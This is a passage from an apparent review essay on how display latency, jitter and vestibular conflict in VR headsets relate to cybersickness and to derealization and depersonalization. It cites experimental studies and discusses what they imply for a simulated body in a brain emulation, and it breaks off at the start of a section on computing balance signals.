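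Jitter is variation in latency from moment to moment, and it may not show up in the average. Stauffert, Niebling and Latoschik (2020) used a motor to turn a tracked controller and compared its true angle with the angle shown on a headset's screen. The delay between the two averaged 56 ms, with a standard deviation of 1.6 ms. When they overloaded the computer, the average hardly changed (54.5 ms), but the standard deviation rose to 8.6 ms.

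A dropped frame is one cause of jitter. If the computer doesn't finish a new picture in time, the display repeats the old one. On a display that refreshes 90 times a second, the repeated picture is 11 ms more out of date than a new one would be.

Frame rate measures how often the picture changes, while latency measures how old the picture is. A film at 24 frames per second can be shown a millisecond or a year after the events in it. In a headset the two are connected because each picture gets older while it stays on the screen.

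A picture can also arrive on time and still be geometrically wrong. Some headsets show the real room through cameras mounted a few centimetres in front of the wearer's eyes, so nearby objects look too big and shift too much when the head moves. In *Geometry Aware Passthrough Mitigates Cybersickness*, El Chemaly, Khattar and colleagues (2025) had 24 people type, walk around obstacles and assemble objects with and without a correction for the position of the eyes. The correction cut the average displacement of the picture from about 3.2 pixels to about 0.7 and reduced nausea, disorientation and total sickness scores. They tried to keep latency the same in both conditions, so delay is unlikely to explain the difference. A body simulation with no delay could still cause sickness if it put the eyes in the wrong place.

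### How a delay becomes an angle

For a steady turn of the head, the error is the angular speed multiplied by the delay. At 100 degrees per second and 20 ms, it is

100 × 0.02 = 2 degrees

or about four times the width of the full moon. The display shows the scene as it should have looked 20 ms earlier, so the whole scene is displaced by 2 degrees in the direction of the turn. As long as the speed of the turn stays constant, so does the displacement, and the scene does not appear to move. It moves when the head speeds up or slows down. At the start of the turn the head drags the scene along with it, and when the head stops, the scene slides back.

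People rarely turn their heads steadily for long. Suppose the head swings from side to side through an angle A in each direction, f times a second, so that its angle is θ(t) = A sin(2πft). With a delay of δ, the display shows the scene for the earlier angle θ(t − δ). The error is

θ(t) − θ(t − δ) = 2A sin(πfδ) cos(2πf(t − δ/2))

and its peak is 2A sin(πfδ). Penner and colleagues recorded a participant whose head swung 15.6 degrees each way at 0.5 cycles per second. For a delay of 33.6 ms the peak error is

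2 × 15.6 × sin(π × 0.5 × 0.0336) ≈ 1.6 degrees

The steady-turn rule gives nearly the same answer, because the head passes through the centre at about 49 degrees per second, and 49 × 0.0336 is also about 1.6.

The scene also appears to swing, at up to about 5 degrees per second. Since the vestibulo-ocular reflex holds the gaze steady in space while the head moves, this false motion makes the image slip across the retina. If the person swings their head twice as often through the same angle, the error roughly doubles and the speed of the false motion roughly quadruples. A delay of any length causes no error while the person keeps still.

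Varying latency behaves differently. If the delay changes at a rate dδ/dt while the head turns at speed ω, the display shows a turn at the speed

ω(1 − dδ/dt)

The scene therefore moves even during a steady turn. For example, if the delay rises and falls by 100 ms once every five seconds, it changes by up to about 0.13 seconds per second. During a turn at 100 degrees per second, the scene then drifts back and forth at up to about 13 degrees per second.

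### How headsets hide delay

Headsets use two methods to reduce these errors. The first is to predict where the head will be when the light reaches the eye. If the head has angle θ and turns at a constant speed ω, its angle after a delay δ will be θ + ωδ. The remaining error comes from the head's acceleration, α, and is about ½αδ². For the swinging head, prediction reduces the error from 1.6 degrees to less than 0.1.

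Prediction works worst when a movement starts or stops abruptly, because the software extrapolates a speed that the head no longer has. Prediction also magnifies noise from the motion sensors. Filtering out this noise takes time, so designers may have to accept more latency to reduce shaking, as Levulis, Rio and colleagues (2025) point out in *Subthreshold Jitter in VR Can Induce Visual Discomfort*.

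The second method is image warping, also called reprojection or time warp. Just before the display lights up, the software reads the head's position again and shifts the finished picture to match. This corrects a pure rotation well. When the head also moves sideways, near objects should shift more than distant ones, so the software needs depth data for the scene. It must also fill in areas that near objects had hidden, usually by stretching the surrounding image. Warping for head movement does not correct other delays, such as lag in the movement of a virtual hand.

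These methods make experiments on commercial headsets hard to interpret. A headset with 40 ms of latency may have errors as small as those of a much faster one during smooth movements, but large errors during sudden movements. Penner and colleagues built their own headset partly to avoid this problem.

### Noticing, disliking and performing worse

A person might notice a delay, dislike it, perform worse because of it or become ill from it. Writers often quote a single threshold for all four effects, but the effects can begin at very different delays.

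Penner and colleagues, who mostly work at Meta's research laboratory, built a headset that uses cameras to show the real surroundings only 2 ms late. Mirrors place the cameras' viewpoint at the wearer's eyes, and the system sends each row of pixels to the screen almost as soon as the camera captures it. The headset doesn't need prediction or warping, so the experimenters could add delay without changing much else.

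In the first study, 27 people used the headset at 2, 14.3 and 29 ms of latency without knowing which setting they had. They tried to catch balls with one hand, trace a path through printed mazes without crossing the lines, and release a button when a light came on. At 2 ms, the odds of catching a ball were about 3.4 times as high as at 29 ms, and participants crossed the maze lines about 20% less often and reacted about 12% faster. The faster reactions show little about ability, because the difference was about 30 ms and the headset showed the light 27 ms later in the slowest condition.

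Participants rated the 2 and 14.3 ms settings as more responsive and more acceptable than 29 ms, but their ratings of 2 and 14.3 ms did not differ reliably. In the second study, thirty new people caught balls at 2, 14.3, 23 and 29 ms and ranked the four settings. They clearly preferred 2 and 14.3 ms to 23 and 29 ms, with no reliable preference within either pair. The boundary for preference in this task therefore lies between 14.3 and 23 ms. Performance worsened even below that boundary, as the odds of a catch were 3.5 times as high at 2 ms as at 14.3 ms.

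The same 30 people also took a test of whether they could detect a delay. Each held a bite bar that allowed the head to turn only from side to side, while a large screen showed a virtual scene. The system predicted head movement so accurately that its effective latency was zero. Participants viewed the scene twice, once with added delay, and chose the more stable view. The detection threshold was the delay at which they chose correctly 75% of the time.

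When virtual spheres hovered above real posts, the mean threshold for detecting delay was 2.8 ms. In a purely virtual city, with no real object for comparison, it was 33.6 ms. The second mean excludes five of the 30 people, who could not reliably detect the delay even at 60 ms, the longest in that test, so the mean for all 30 must be at least 38 ms. People who were sensitive in one scene tended to be sensitive in the other, but their thresholds did not predict how they rated or ranked the delays when catching balls.

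Differences between the tasks explain much of why people disliked a delay of 23 ms, even though they needed more than 33 ms, on average, to notice one in the virtual city. Someone catching a ball can feel where their hand is, and a late picture doesn't delay the ball. At 5 metres per second, a ball travels about 15 centimetres in 29 ms. People can therefore notice the delay through touch and missed catches, even if the scene looks stable.

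Penner and colleagues used questionnaires about responsiveness, acceptability, success, effort and frustration. They did not measure sickness, so the boundary between 14.3 and 23 ms cannot be used as a limit for avoiding nausea.

The threshold for noticing delay also depends heavily on the method used to measure it. In 2001 Allison and colleagues asked people whether a virtual world seemed to move. The added delay had to reach 180 to 320 ms, on top of the system's existing 120 ms, before half of them said it did. People can detect much smaller delays when they compare two views directly, but nobody living in a simulated world would have an undelayed view to compare against.

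Performance can suffer at delays that few people would notice. *Measuring motion-to-photon latency for sensorimotor experiments with virtual reality systems* (Warburton, Mon-Williams and colleagues, 2023) cites experiments in which an extra 17 ms made it harder to keep a pointer on a moving target and 40 ms made handwriting slower and less accurate. *Effects of End-to-end Latency on User Experience and Performance* (Caserman, Martinussen and Göbel, 2019) describes an experiment in which researchers raised the latency of one side of a virtual body from 45 to 200 ms. Only three of ten people noticed, but the group walked more slowly and took longer steps on the delayed side to compensate.

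### Constant delay and sickness

The early evidence comes from simulators with delays that were very long by today's standards. In 1988 Frank and colleagues delayed the picture and the moving platform of a driving simulator by up to 340 ms. Both delays affected the 54 drivers, but delaying the picture was worse. In 1996 Wildzunas and colleagues compared delays from 67 to 533 ms in a flight simulator. Pilots noticed delays mainly above 267 ms, and only the 533 ms delay significantly increased sickness.

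Headset experiments have mostly found more sickness with more delay. *Latency and Cybersickness* (Stauffert, Niebling and Latoschik, 2020) reviewed eleven experiments. In two by DiZio and Lackner, with delays from 21 to 355 ms, lag made participants ill only when they moved their heads, as the derivation above predicts. Caserman and colleagues tested 21 people who could see a virtual body copying their own movements. Sickness rose significantly above 63 ms of delay, people took longer to finish their task above 69 ms, and their sense of owning the virtual body weakened only above 101 ms.

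Other experiments found no clear overall effect of delay on sickness. In 2011 Moss and Muth mounted a camera on a headset, added 200 ms of constant delay and found no clear increase in sickness. A comparison of 18 and 28 ms during ordinary games on smartphone headsets found differences between individuals but none across the whole sample. Waltemate and colleagues reported no sickness even at 350 ms, but they had delayed people's reflections in a virtual mirror. A late reflection doesn't make the whole room appear to move, so this result is weak evidence about the effects of delaying the whole scene.

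Null results in this field are weak evidence because people vary so much in how easily they get sick. In *Beyond the Lab*, Gottsacker, Bruder and colleagues (2026) collected data from 263 people using their own headsets and confirmed that sex, general susceptibility and the expectation of becoming sick all affect sickness scores. A small experiment with different people in each condition could easily miss a moderate effect of delay.

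### The gap between the virtual and the physical head

In 2020 Stephen Palmisano, Robert Allison and Juno Kim proposed a measure that might help make sense of these results. It is the gap, at any moment, between the position of the physical head and that of the virtual head for which the headset draws the scene. They suggested that large and changing gaps cause sickness. For a rotating head, the gap caused by delay is the error derived above. At 212 ms, the longest delay in two of the group's experiments, the swinging head from the earlier example would produce a gap of about 10 degrees.

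Both of those experiments, with 14 and 30 people, found more sickness at longer delays. Kim and Palmisano (2019), in *Perceived Scene Stability Predicts Presence and Cybersickness*, also asked people how stable the scene looked as they nodded in time with a metronome. Longer delays made the scene look less stable, and faster nodding made this worse. People who saw more instability became sicker and felt less present in the virtual place. This last finding is a correlation, but the effect of head speed is what we would expect if the size of the gap matters.

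Palmisano and colleagues later used delay to test this account against the subjective-vertical theory, which attributes sickness to errors about the direction of gravity. They had people either nod or turn their heads from side to side, and delayed the scene's response to one kind of rotation at a time. A delay in side-to-side turning made people about as sick as a delay in nodding, although the subjective-vertical theory predicts that it should be nearly harmless, because an upright person's head keeps the same angle to gravity as it turns. When the delay affected the movement people were making, the gap predicted about three quarters of the variation in sickness. These results make it less likely that an emulation's body simulation need only get gravity right.

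A researcher can calculate the gap from tracking data without knowing what the brain expects, which makes it more practical than Oman's conflict signal. But because the gap leaves out those expectations, it is open to Reason's objection that people often get better while the mismatch stays the same, so it can't be the whole explanation.

### Delay that varies

Moss and Muth's null result led researchers at Clemson University to suspect that changes in the delay, rather than the delay itself, had made people ill in earlier experiments. Those experiments used motion trackers, and Wu and colleagues had found that the delay in one such sensor drifted up and down by 20 to 100 ms. St. Pierre, Banerjee and colleagues (2015) tested this idea in *The effects of 0.2 Hz varying latency with 20–100 ms varying amplitude*, using a camera on a headset, which needs no tracker. They assigned 30 people to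 each of four conditions. Participants looked for objects around a room, turning their heads every three seconds for five two-minute periods. In two conditions the delay rose and fell once every five seconds.

| Delay | Range | Mean peak sickness score | Withdrew, out of 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short and constant | 70 ms | 24 | 0 |
| Long and constant | 270 ms | 27 | 2 |
| Varying by the same amount in each cycle | 70–270 ms | 35 | 2 |
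| Varying by a random amount in each cycle | at most 70–270 ms | 61 | 7 |

Scores are from the Simulator Sickness Questionnaire. The two varying conditions together produced significantly more sickness than the two constant ones, although their average delay was only 170 ms. The constant conditions did not differ significantly from each other, but this does not show that constant delay is harmless. Scores varied so much that the true effect of the extra 200 ms could be anything from a decrease of about 12 points to an increase of about 18.

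Nearly all the effect of variation came from the random condition. Scores were only 7 points higher with regular variation than with the long constant delay, which is less than the standard error of that difference. The swings in the random condition were smaller on average, because their amplitude varied from cycle to cycle between 20 and 100 ms, while in the regular condition it was always 100 ms. This suggests that unpredictability caused the harm, which would fit the finding that irregular motion makes passengers sicker than regular motion.

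But a follow-up does not support that interpretation. Kinsella and colleagues (2016) gave 120 people delays whose size varied either regularly or randomly, and either once every five seconds or once a second. According to Stauffert and colleagues, the slower variation was more sickening and randomness did not matter. If the amount of false motion determined sickness, we would expect the faster variation to be worse, because it makes the scene drift up to five times as fast during a turn. Real motion is also most sickening at about the slower rate.

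Real computers produce irregular spikes in latency more often than smooth waves. In 2018, Stauffert and colleagues added spikes modelled on measurements from a real system to the head tracking of a commercial headset. Forty-five people spent about ten minutes walking around a virtual room looking for spheres, and the group with spikes reported significantly more sickness. Caserman and colleagues point out that almost half the participants didn't notice the jitter.

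Stauffert, Niebling and Latoschik argued in an earlier paper, *A Latency and Latency Jitter Simulation Framework with OSVR* (2017), that jitter is worse than constant delay because users cannot adapt to it. This is plausible, since a brain could learn to expect a constant 50 ms delay but could not learn to predict a random spike. However, none of these experiments lasted long enough to test the idea. If they are right, engineers could help by holding early signals back to keep the delay constant, though this would add a little latency.

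### Shaking too small to notice

Levulis and colleagues, also at Meta, studied jitter in the position of the viewpoint rather than in timing. They first tested nine people on a large screen one metre away. The smallest shaking these people could detect was 0.23 mm to either side of the centre, at 12 cycles per second. Then 38 people played a puzzle game in a headset for three 90-minute sessions on different days. The picture was normal in one session, and in the other two the viewpoint shook up and down 18 times a second, by about 0.06 mm or 0.15 mm.

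Only two people mentioned anything that sounded like shaking, both after the session with the larger amount, yet discomfort grew faster in both shaking conditions than without shaking. Players rated their discomfort every ten minutes on a scale where 1 means slight uneasiness. The researchers' statistical model predicted that an average player would reach 1 after 58 minutes with the smaller shaking, 62 with the larger and 148 with none. The uncertainty ranges were wide and overlapped, and the 148-minute figure extrapolates well beyond the end of the session.

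One reason for caution is that the Simulator Sickness Questionnaire, which participants completed only before and after each session, showed no significant effect. Another is that the larger shaking was no worse than the smaller for the average player, although it was worse for people prone to motion sickness. It may also have been slightly visible. At half a metre, a typical distance for this game, 0.15 mm is about one minute of arc, slightly above the smallest movement people could detect on the large screen.

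Still, the experiment gives some reason to doubt that an unnoticed error is safe. It also shows how the usual measurements could miss the problem. Saredakis and colleagues found that 91% of the experiments in their review exposed people to virtual reality for less than 20 minutes, and the average player in this one felt almost nothing by then. An emulated person would spend far longer than 90 minutes in a simulated body. But it would be a mistake to infer a severe effect over months from a mild one over 90 minutes, because nobody knows whether the discomfort would keep rising, level off or fade.

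### Limits on latency

Engineers often give 15 to 20 ms as the maximum latency for a comfortable headset. Penner and colleagues trace this figure to a paper that describes it as a broad consensus, and they note that it is hard to verify on headsets that use prediction and warping. It does agree well with their own boundary for preference. Experiments on sickness do not support any particular limit, because one found an increase above 63 ms, another found one only at 533 ms, and others found no increase at 200 ms or more.

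In 2023 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency introduced provisions for virtual reality headsets in helicopter simulators. According to Perez, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Strategies to manage human factors in mixed reality helicopter pilot training*, these limit head-tracking latency and also cover alignment, colour and field of view. Their main purpose is to make training realistic, because a simulator with the wrong cues can teach pilots the wrong responses. Realism can conflict with comfort. Narrowing the field of view is a common way to reduce sickness in virtual reality, but the rules require a continuous view of 40 degrees to either side.

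## Derealization and depersonalization from vestibular disturbance and virtual reality

A simulated body that never made its owner ill might still leave them feeling that the world, or their own body, was unreal. Most experiments on delay relied on a sickness questionnaire that has no items on either feeling, so they provide little evidence about this. The best evidence comes from people with balance disorders. Grigsby and Johnston described feelings of unreality in patients with Ménière's disease, a disorder of the inner ear, as early as 1989. There is less research on virtual reality, and it is more recent.

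### What the two states are

In derealization, the surroundings seem strange, dreamlike or far away. In depersonalization, people feel detached from themselves, often as if they were watching their own body or thoughts from outside. The two usually occur together, so most researchers combine them into one score. Černis, Antonović and colleagues describe both as distressing in *Depersonalisation-derealisation as a transdiagnostic treatment target*. However, mild episodes are common and don't always bother people. About 1 to 2% of people have a chronic form that disrupts daily life.

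Most of the vestibular studies use a 28-item inventory that Cox and Swinson published in 2002 for people with panic disorder. People rate each item from 0 (does not occur) to 4 (very severe), for a maximum score of 112. Some items, such as feeling separated from one's body, describe depersonalization or derealization directly. Others cover déjà vu, poor concentration, dizziness and a sense of walking on shifting ground. A dizzy person can therefore score several points without feeling that anything is unreal.

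Nausea is easier to separate from derealization and depersonalization. A seasick passenger may still experience the ship as real, and people can feel detached from their bodies without feeling nauseated.

A weak sense of presence is different from derealization. Presence is the feeling of being in the virtual place rather than in the room where one put on the headset. A headset user with little presence feels that they are looking at a screen, and the room around them still seems real. An emulated person in a virtual world would have no such room, so if they didn't feel present in the virtual world, they wouldn't feel present anywhere. This might be hard to tell apart from derealization.

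Finally, derealization is a feeling, not a belief. People with the disorder know that the world is real, and psychiatrists require this insight for the diagnosis. Conversely, an emulated woman could know that a computer generates her kitchen and not have derealization, if the kitchen looked familiar, her hands felt like her own, and she thought about the computing no more than other people think about the atoms in their tables. Even if her world had crude graphics, and so was not convincing in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, it might not feel strange to her once she was used to it.

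In practice, derealization could easily be confused with knowing that one's surroundings are simulated. An emulated person might agree on the inventory that her surroundings were "unreal" simply because she took the word literally. The opposite mistake seems more dangerous. If she did have derealization and complained that nothing felt real, the operators could dismiss the complaint as an accurate description of a simulation. They would do better to ask whether the kitchen felt different from how kitchens used to feel. Knowing about the simulation might also frighten some people, and the fear might bring on derealization even if every sensory signal were perfect.

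### Patients with balance disorders

Sang, Jáuregui-Renaud and colleagues (2006), in *Depersonalisation/derealisation symptoms in vestibular disease*, gave the inventory to 50 patients with disease of the inner ear or its nerve and to 121 healthy people, including 50 matched to the patients by age. The patients had more symptoms, and their symptoms were more severe. Apart from dizziness, they most often reported feeling that they were walking on shifting ground, that their body was strange or out of control, and that they were "spaced out". The healthy people mostly reported déjà vu and trouble concentrating. The answers could be used to tell patients from healthy people correctly 92% of the time, although the items about dizziness presumably helped.

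Sang and colleagues also tested whether a false balance signal could produce the symptoms in 20 patients and 20 healthy people. They used caloric stimulation, a routine clinical test in which a doctor runs warm or cool water into one ear. The water warms or cools the fluid in the nearest semicircular canal, which makes the fluid circulate and bend the cupula as a real turn would. Meanwhile, the other ear, the eyes and the neck continue to signal that the head is still. The healthy people reported feelings of unreality that they said were new to them, and the patients reported feelings they recognised from their illness.

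This experiment is more informative than comparing patients with healthy people, because the experimenters caused the disturbance themselves. The disturbance resembles a wrong signal from one semicircular canal in a simulated body.

*Personality changes in patients with vestibular dysfunction* (Smith and Darlington, 2013) reports that later work with the same inventory found the highest scores in patients who had lost vestibular function on both sides. Among the patients, those with a weak canal on one side and no trouble with balance scored lowest. Patients with loss on both sides hardly ever get motion sick, yet they seem to be among the people most prone to feelings of unreality. If this holds for emulations, leaving out the balance signals could eventually rid an emulated person of nausea but still leave them with derealization.

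Toupet, Van Nechel and colleagues (2019), in *Influence of Visual and Vestibular Hypersensitivity on Derealization and Depersonalization*, studied a much larger group, 319 patients who had been dizzy for more than three months. They gave one point per symptom, up to a maximum of 28. The average was 4.7, which is fairly low given that dizziness itself earned a point. When patients recalled how they had felt during a past spell of vertigo, the average was 9.6, and 25 of the 28 symptoms were more common.

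Patients who reported motion sickness averaged 6.8, against 4.4 for the rest. Those who got especially dizzy from everyday movement or busy scenes averaged 6.9, against 4.2. The gaps were about as large for anxiety (6.0 against 3.0) and depression (7.6 against 3.6). The study had no healthy comparison group and collected all its data at one point in time, so the results cannot show which problems led to which. The higher scores for vertigo spells also depend on patients' memory.

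*The role of the vestibular system in depersonalization and derealization* (Cento, Gammeri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 23 studies of this kind. Fourteen of the 15 studies of patients found symptoms, as did six of the eight in which experimenters stimulated the balance organs of healthy people. These counts don't show how strong the symptoms were, but they make it unlikely that the original finding was a fluke. Two of the stimulation studies didn't find symptoms, which suggests that stimulation doesn't reliably produce them in everyone.

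### A spatial frame that does not fit, or anxiety

Sang and colleagues proposed that the symptoms arise when the brain can't form a coherent frame of spatial reference. The brain locates the body and the things around it by combining signals from the eyes, balance organs, muscles and skin. If one semicircular canal falsely signals a turn to the left, no single interpretation fits all the signals. Either the person and the room are turning together, or the person is still and the canal's signal is false. Until the brain settles on one interpretation, the person's position in the room is uncertain, and they may feel separated from their surroundings.

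The conflict theory of motion sickness does not by itself explain derealization. In Oman's observer model, the brain always has a definite estimate of how the body is moving, even when the conflict is large. No term in the equations represents a feeling that the world is unreal, so an account of derealization must also explain how a wrong or unstable estimate leads to that feeling.

Some brain evidence fits the proposal. The temporoparietal junction, a region above and behind the ear, combines balance signals with vision and touch. Smith and Darlington describe an imaging experiment in which researchers changed where people felt they were by stroking their backs in or out of time with strokes on a virtual body. Activity in this region changed with the felt location. The same researchers examined nine neurological patients who had out-of-body experiences, and eight had damage in the right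 temporal or parietal lobe, usually around this junction. But an out-of-body experience is more extreme than ordinary depersonalization, and damage to such a region could produce it in several ways.

Comparing patients who have lost different senses also supports the idea of a spatial frame. Jáuregui-Renaud and colleagues gave the inventory to people with hearing loss, vestibular disease or disease of both retinas. Smith and Darlington report that symptoms were more common and more severe in the vestibular and retinal groups than in people with hearing loss. Vision and balance contribute more than hearing to a person's sense of where they are. If the general distress of losing a sense caused the symptoms, people with hearing loss should score high too. If the spatial account is right, the patients who are worst at keeping track of their position should also feel most unreal, but this relationship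 is only moderate. In *Depersonalisation/derealisation symptoms and updating orientation in patients with vestibular disease* (2008), errors on an orientation task accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores.

The rival explanation is anxiety. Derealization is common in panic attacks, vertigo is frightening, and many people with balance disorders become anxious, so the false signal might cause derealization only by frightening people.

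Kolev, Georgieva-Zhostova and Berthoz (2014), in *Anxiety Changes Depersonalization and Derealization Symptoms in Vestibular Patients*, divided 42 patients by whether they had symptoms of anxiety. The 24 anxious patients averaged 23 on the inventory and the 18 others averaged 9, while the median among 18 healthy people was 1. Both groups of patients were more likely than healthy people to feel spaced out, to find their surroundings strange and to feel that their body was different in some way. But only the anxious patients were significantly more likely than healthy people to feel as if they were in a dream, or detached from their surroundings or their body.

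These last feelings are the clearest examples of derealization and depersonalization. The result suggests that a vestibular fault by itself produces something milder and more physical. But the groups were small, so the calmer patients might have had a modest increase that was too small for the statistical tests to detect. Some patients may also have become anxious because feeling detached from one's own body is alarming.

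*How vestibular dysfunction transforms into symptoms of depersonalization and derealization?* (2023) combines the two explanations. In its three-step model, vestibular damage leads to spatial disorientation and anxiety, which then lead to feelings of unreality. People who had lost inner-ear function on both sides were disoriented and prone to panic, and had raised depersonalization and derealization scores. People with Machado-Joseph disease, which damages the cerebellum, also had weak canal responses and were also disoriented, but their anxiety and their scores were normal, so disorientation alone was not enough to cause the symptoms. However, they also had normal responses from the saccule, one of the organs that sense gravity, so the gravity signal might have protected them, rather than their normal anxiety levels. Which of the two protected them matters for an emulation, because a body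 simulation could do much more to get gravity right than to keep a person calm.

A more recent experiment counts against anxiety as the whole explanation. In *Comparing caloric and self-experienced dizziness symptoms*, Pomper, Rabe and colleagues (2025) asked patients to rate 30 symptoms twice, once for their worst episode of dizziness and once for the caloric test. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, the 49 patients with inner-ear disorders did not find the test more like their own dizziness than did the 34 patients whose dizziness had other causes.

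Fourteen of those 34 had functional dizziness, in which the balance system seems to be working abnormally without damage that would explain it. During the caloric test, these patients reported much stronger depersonalization and derealization than the patients with inner-ear disorders did, but their anxiety and nausea were only slightly different. Judging by their eye movements, their physical response to the water was no stronger either. So people can receive a similar false signal and be about equally anxious, yet differ greatly in how unreal they feel. This exploratory finding in 14 people needs repeating. If it is right, engineers could not predict an emulated person's derealization from the size of the sensory error alone, because much would depend on the brain they had copied.

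The patient studies suggest that false balance signals can trigger derealization and depersonalization, and that anxiety often makes them worse. *How the Balance System May Contribute to Feeling “Unreal” or Disconnected* (On The Level magazine, 2026) notes that the review by Cento and colleagues found that symptoms often ease as vestibular function recovers. Either false balance signals or anxiety could explain this, since people presumably also become less anxious when they stop being dizzy.

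### Opposite results in amputees

Two experiments on phantom pain, the pain people feel in a missing limb, provide an awkward test. Both came from the same research unit in Mexico City and used caloric stimulation and a rotating chair. The chair spins the person and then shifts a few centimetres sideways, so the spin pushes outward on the utricle in one ear.

Aranda-Moreno, Jáuregui-Renaud and colleagues (2019), in *Stimulation of the Semicircular Canals or the Utricles by Clinical Tests*, treated 34 people with diabetes who had each lost a leg. Díaz-López, Miguel-Puga and colleagues (2025), in *Vestibular Versus Cochlear Stimulation on the Relief of Phantom Pain*, treated 125 people who had lost fingers in accidents, and added a control condition of clicks played into one ear. The table gives average scores out of 112 on the 28-item inventory.

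| Participants | Stimulus | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leg amputees, 2019 | First session, water or chair | 18 | 10 |
| Leg amputees, 2019 | Second session, the other of the two | 16 | 11 |
| Finger amputees, 2025 | Water in the ear | 9.5 | 13.2 |
| Finger amputees, 2025 | Rotating chair | 9.2 | 13.2 |
| Finger amputees, 2025 | Clicks | 9.1 | 8.2 |

Pain decreased after vestibular stimulation in both experiments, but feelings of unreality decreased in the first and increased in the second. Chance fluctuation does not explain the leg amputees' decrease in unreality very well, because their average was back up to 16 a week later and then fell again. There was no sham treatment, so they may have felt better because they expected to. Stimulation may also affect people differently. About 80% of the leg amputees already felt that their body was strange before the first session,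 compared with half of the finger amputees, and new signals might have interrupted an existing distortion.

Both papers attribute their results to the brain updating its experience of the body when the senses conflict. This explanation fits an increase and a decrease equally well, so neither result supports it much.

The 2025 experiment deserves more weight because it was larger, each participant received all three stimuli in random order, and scores did not rise after the clicks. It found an effect in the same direction as Sang and colleagues did, but the effect was small. The rise of about 4 points out of 112 could come largely from the items on dizziness and shifting ground, since the water gave people vertigo. The clicks made nobody dizzy, so comparing them with the water cannot rule this out. At least one relevant symptom, a feeling that the body was strange or different, did become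 more common after the water. None of the 125 participants said such feelings caused them any discomfort, so a higher score on the inventory does not by itself mean that somebody is suffering.

### Virtual reality

In *Out-of-Body Experience in Virtual Reality Induces Acute Dissociation*, Van Heugten-van der Kloet, Cosgrave and colleagues (2018) tried to produce detachment in 25 visitors to a museum in Oxford. Each visitor sat in a swivel chair, wearing a headset that showed live video from a camera about three metres in front of them, so they saw themselves from outside. One experimenter touched the visitor's shoulder while another touched the matching point below the camera. The visitor then raised an arm while an experimenter behind the camera copied the movement, and finally tried to catch a ball thrown at the camera. The exercises took at most five minutes.

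The visitors answered 19 questions about dissociation, which includes gaps in memory as well as depersonalization and derealization. Their average answer rose from 0.19 to 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 4. The feeling that their body had changed, for instance in size, rose most, from 0.08 to 1.16. None reported nausea, but the experimenters asked only once, near the start.

Some of these answers accurately described what the camera had shown. People were asked whether they felt as if they were looking at things from outside their body, which was the view they had been given, and whether they saw things as if through a wide-angle lens, which the camera had. A sense that things were unusually real and clear also counted towards the total, although it sounds like the opposite of derealization. There was no control group, and the researchers acknowledge that the visitors could easily have guessed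 what they were supposed to feel. The experiment shows that five minutes of strange video can make people report detachment, but it is a poor guide to ordinary virtual reality.

Peckmann and colleagues (2022) came closer to ordinary use with a randomized comparison of gaming in a headset and on a normal computer. The symptoms from virtual reality were mild and soon passed, as Dolan (2022) reported in *Virtual reality can induce mild and transient symptoms of depersonalization and derealization*. The comparison with a computer matters because any absorbing game might leave people a little dazed. It doesn't isolate sensory conflict, however, because a headset differs from a monitor in many other ways, such as filling the field of view, hiding the real room and being less familiar to most people.

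*Experiences of Depersonalization/Derealization Among Users of Virtual Reality Applications* (Barreda-Ángeles and Hartmann, 2023) examines long-term use through a survey of 754 users, who reported their symptoms and how much time they had spent in virtual reality over the previous six months. Such a survey has trouble separating cause from selection. People who feel unreal after using a headset may stop using it, which would make heavy use look safer than it is. People who already feel detached from the real world may spend more time in virtual ones, which would make heavy use look more harmful than it is. An emulated person could not choose how much time to spend in a virtual world, so even a clear relationship between hours and symptoms would be hard to apply to them.

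In *Trait dissociation is associated with dissociative experiences arising from disrupted multisensory integration*, 100 people wore a headset that showed their own body from the normal viewpoint while they or a researcher brushed their arm. The researchers delayed the picture by varying amounts, so people saw each stroke after they felt it. The longer the delay, the more strongly they felt that the body was not theirs, and people who were prone to dissociation in daily life felt this more. HearingTracker's *Depersonalisation/derealisation in virtual reality is associated with vestibular sensitivity* describes a 2026 study in which people with more sensitive balance systems had more depersonalization and derealization after virtual reality. This is a correlation, but a general effect of wearing a headset would not obviously explain it.

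### Conflict, content, novelty or the return

At least four things could make people feel detached after using a headset. Their senses may give conflicting signals, the content may be strange (as it was in the museum), the experience may be new, or the real room may look odd after an hour somewhere else. An emulated person who lived permanently in one virtual world would not keep going back and forth, the novelty would wear off, and designers could choose ordinary content. But the sensory conflict would continue for as long as the body simulation remained faulty.

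What people see clearly matters in some cases. The museum visitors saw themselves from across the room, which probably felt strange. Content is a less likely explanation for the delayed video result, because people saw the same arm and the same brush and only the timing changed. Novelty and the return from virtual reality cannot easily explain it either, since every delay was equally new and people were judging a body they could still see in the headset. This is the best evidence that an error in timing can cause a feeling close to depersonalization. But losing the sense that a body is one's own is only one part of depersonalization, and the experiment does not show that delay makes the surroundings seem unreal.

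The evidence for derealization comes mostly from the caloric experiments. A caloric test involves no virtual world, so participants cannot be reacting to the content of one or to leaving it. Novelty might explain part of what the healthy participants felt, since having water run into one's ear is new to most people. It explains the patients' feelings less well, because they said the feelings were familiar from their illness. So sensory conflict can probably produce derealization on its own, at least when it is strong enough to cause vertigo.

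Headsets rarely produce a conflict that strong, and the mild, brief derealization that follows an ordinary gaming session may instead come from returning to the real world. Researchers usually measure derealization after people have taken the headset off, when any effect of returning would be strongest. They could separate the two causes by asking people how real the virtual room feels while they are still in it, and by running the same game at two latencies. If the derealization appeared only after the headset came off, it would have little relevance to an emulated person who never leaves the simulation.

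## Which sensory errors would arise inside an emulation

Much of the sickness in virtual reality arises because a headset changes what its wearer sees but cannot move the fluid in the wearer's inner ears. An emulated person would not have this limitation. The body simulation would keep a single record of the virtual head's motion and could use it to compute the signals from the eyes, the balance organs and the neck muscles. If the head turned at 30 degrees per second, the eyes and the semicircular canals would both signal that speed.

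This is probably the best reason to doubt the argument's second premise, that a simulated body would produce conflicting or late signals. Another reason is that a slow computer need not make the signals late, because the brain model can be paused until its next input is ready. Both objections apply to some designs, but they are weaker for an emulation that operates a robot, deals with the outside world in real time or has a badly calibrated body.

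### Computing the balance signals

Sandberg and Bostrom are almost certainly right that the balance signals would take little computation. A programmer can probably treat the fluid in the semicircular canals as flowing smoothly, and one or two short equations per canal reproduce the fluid's main behavior.

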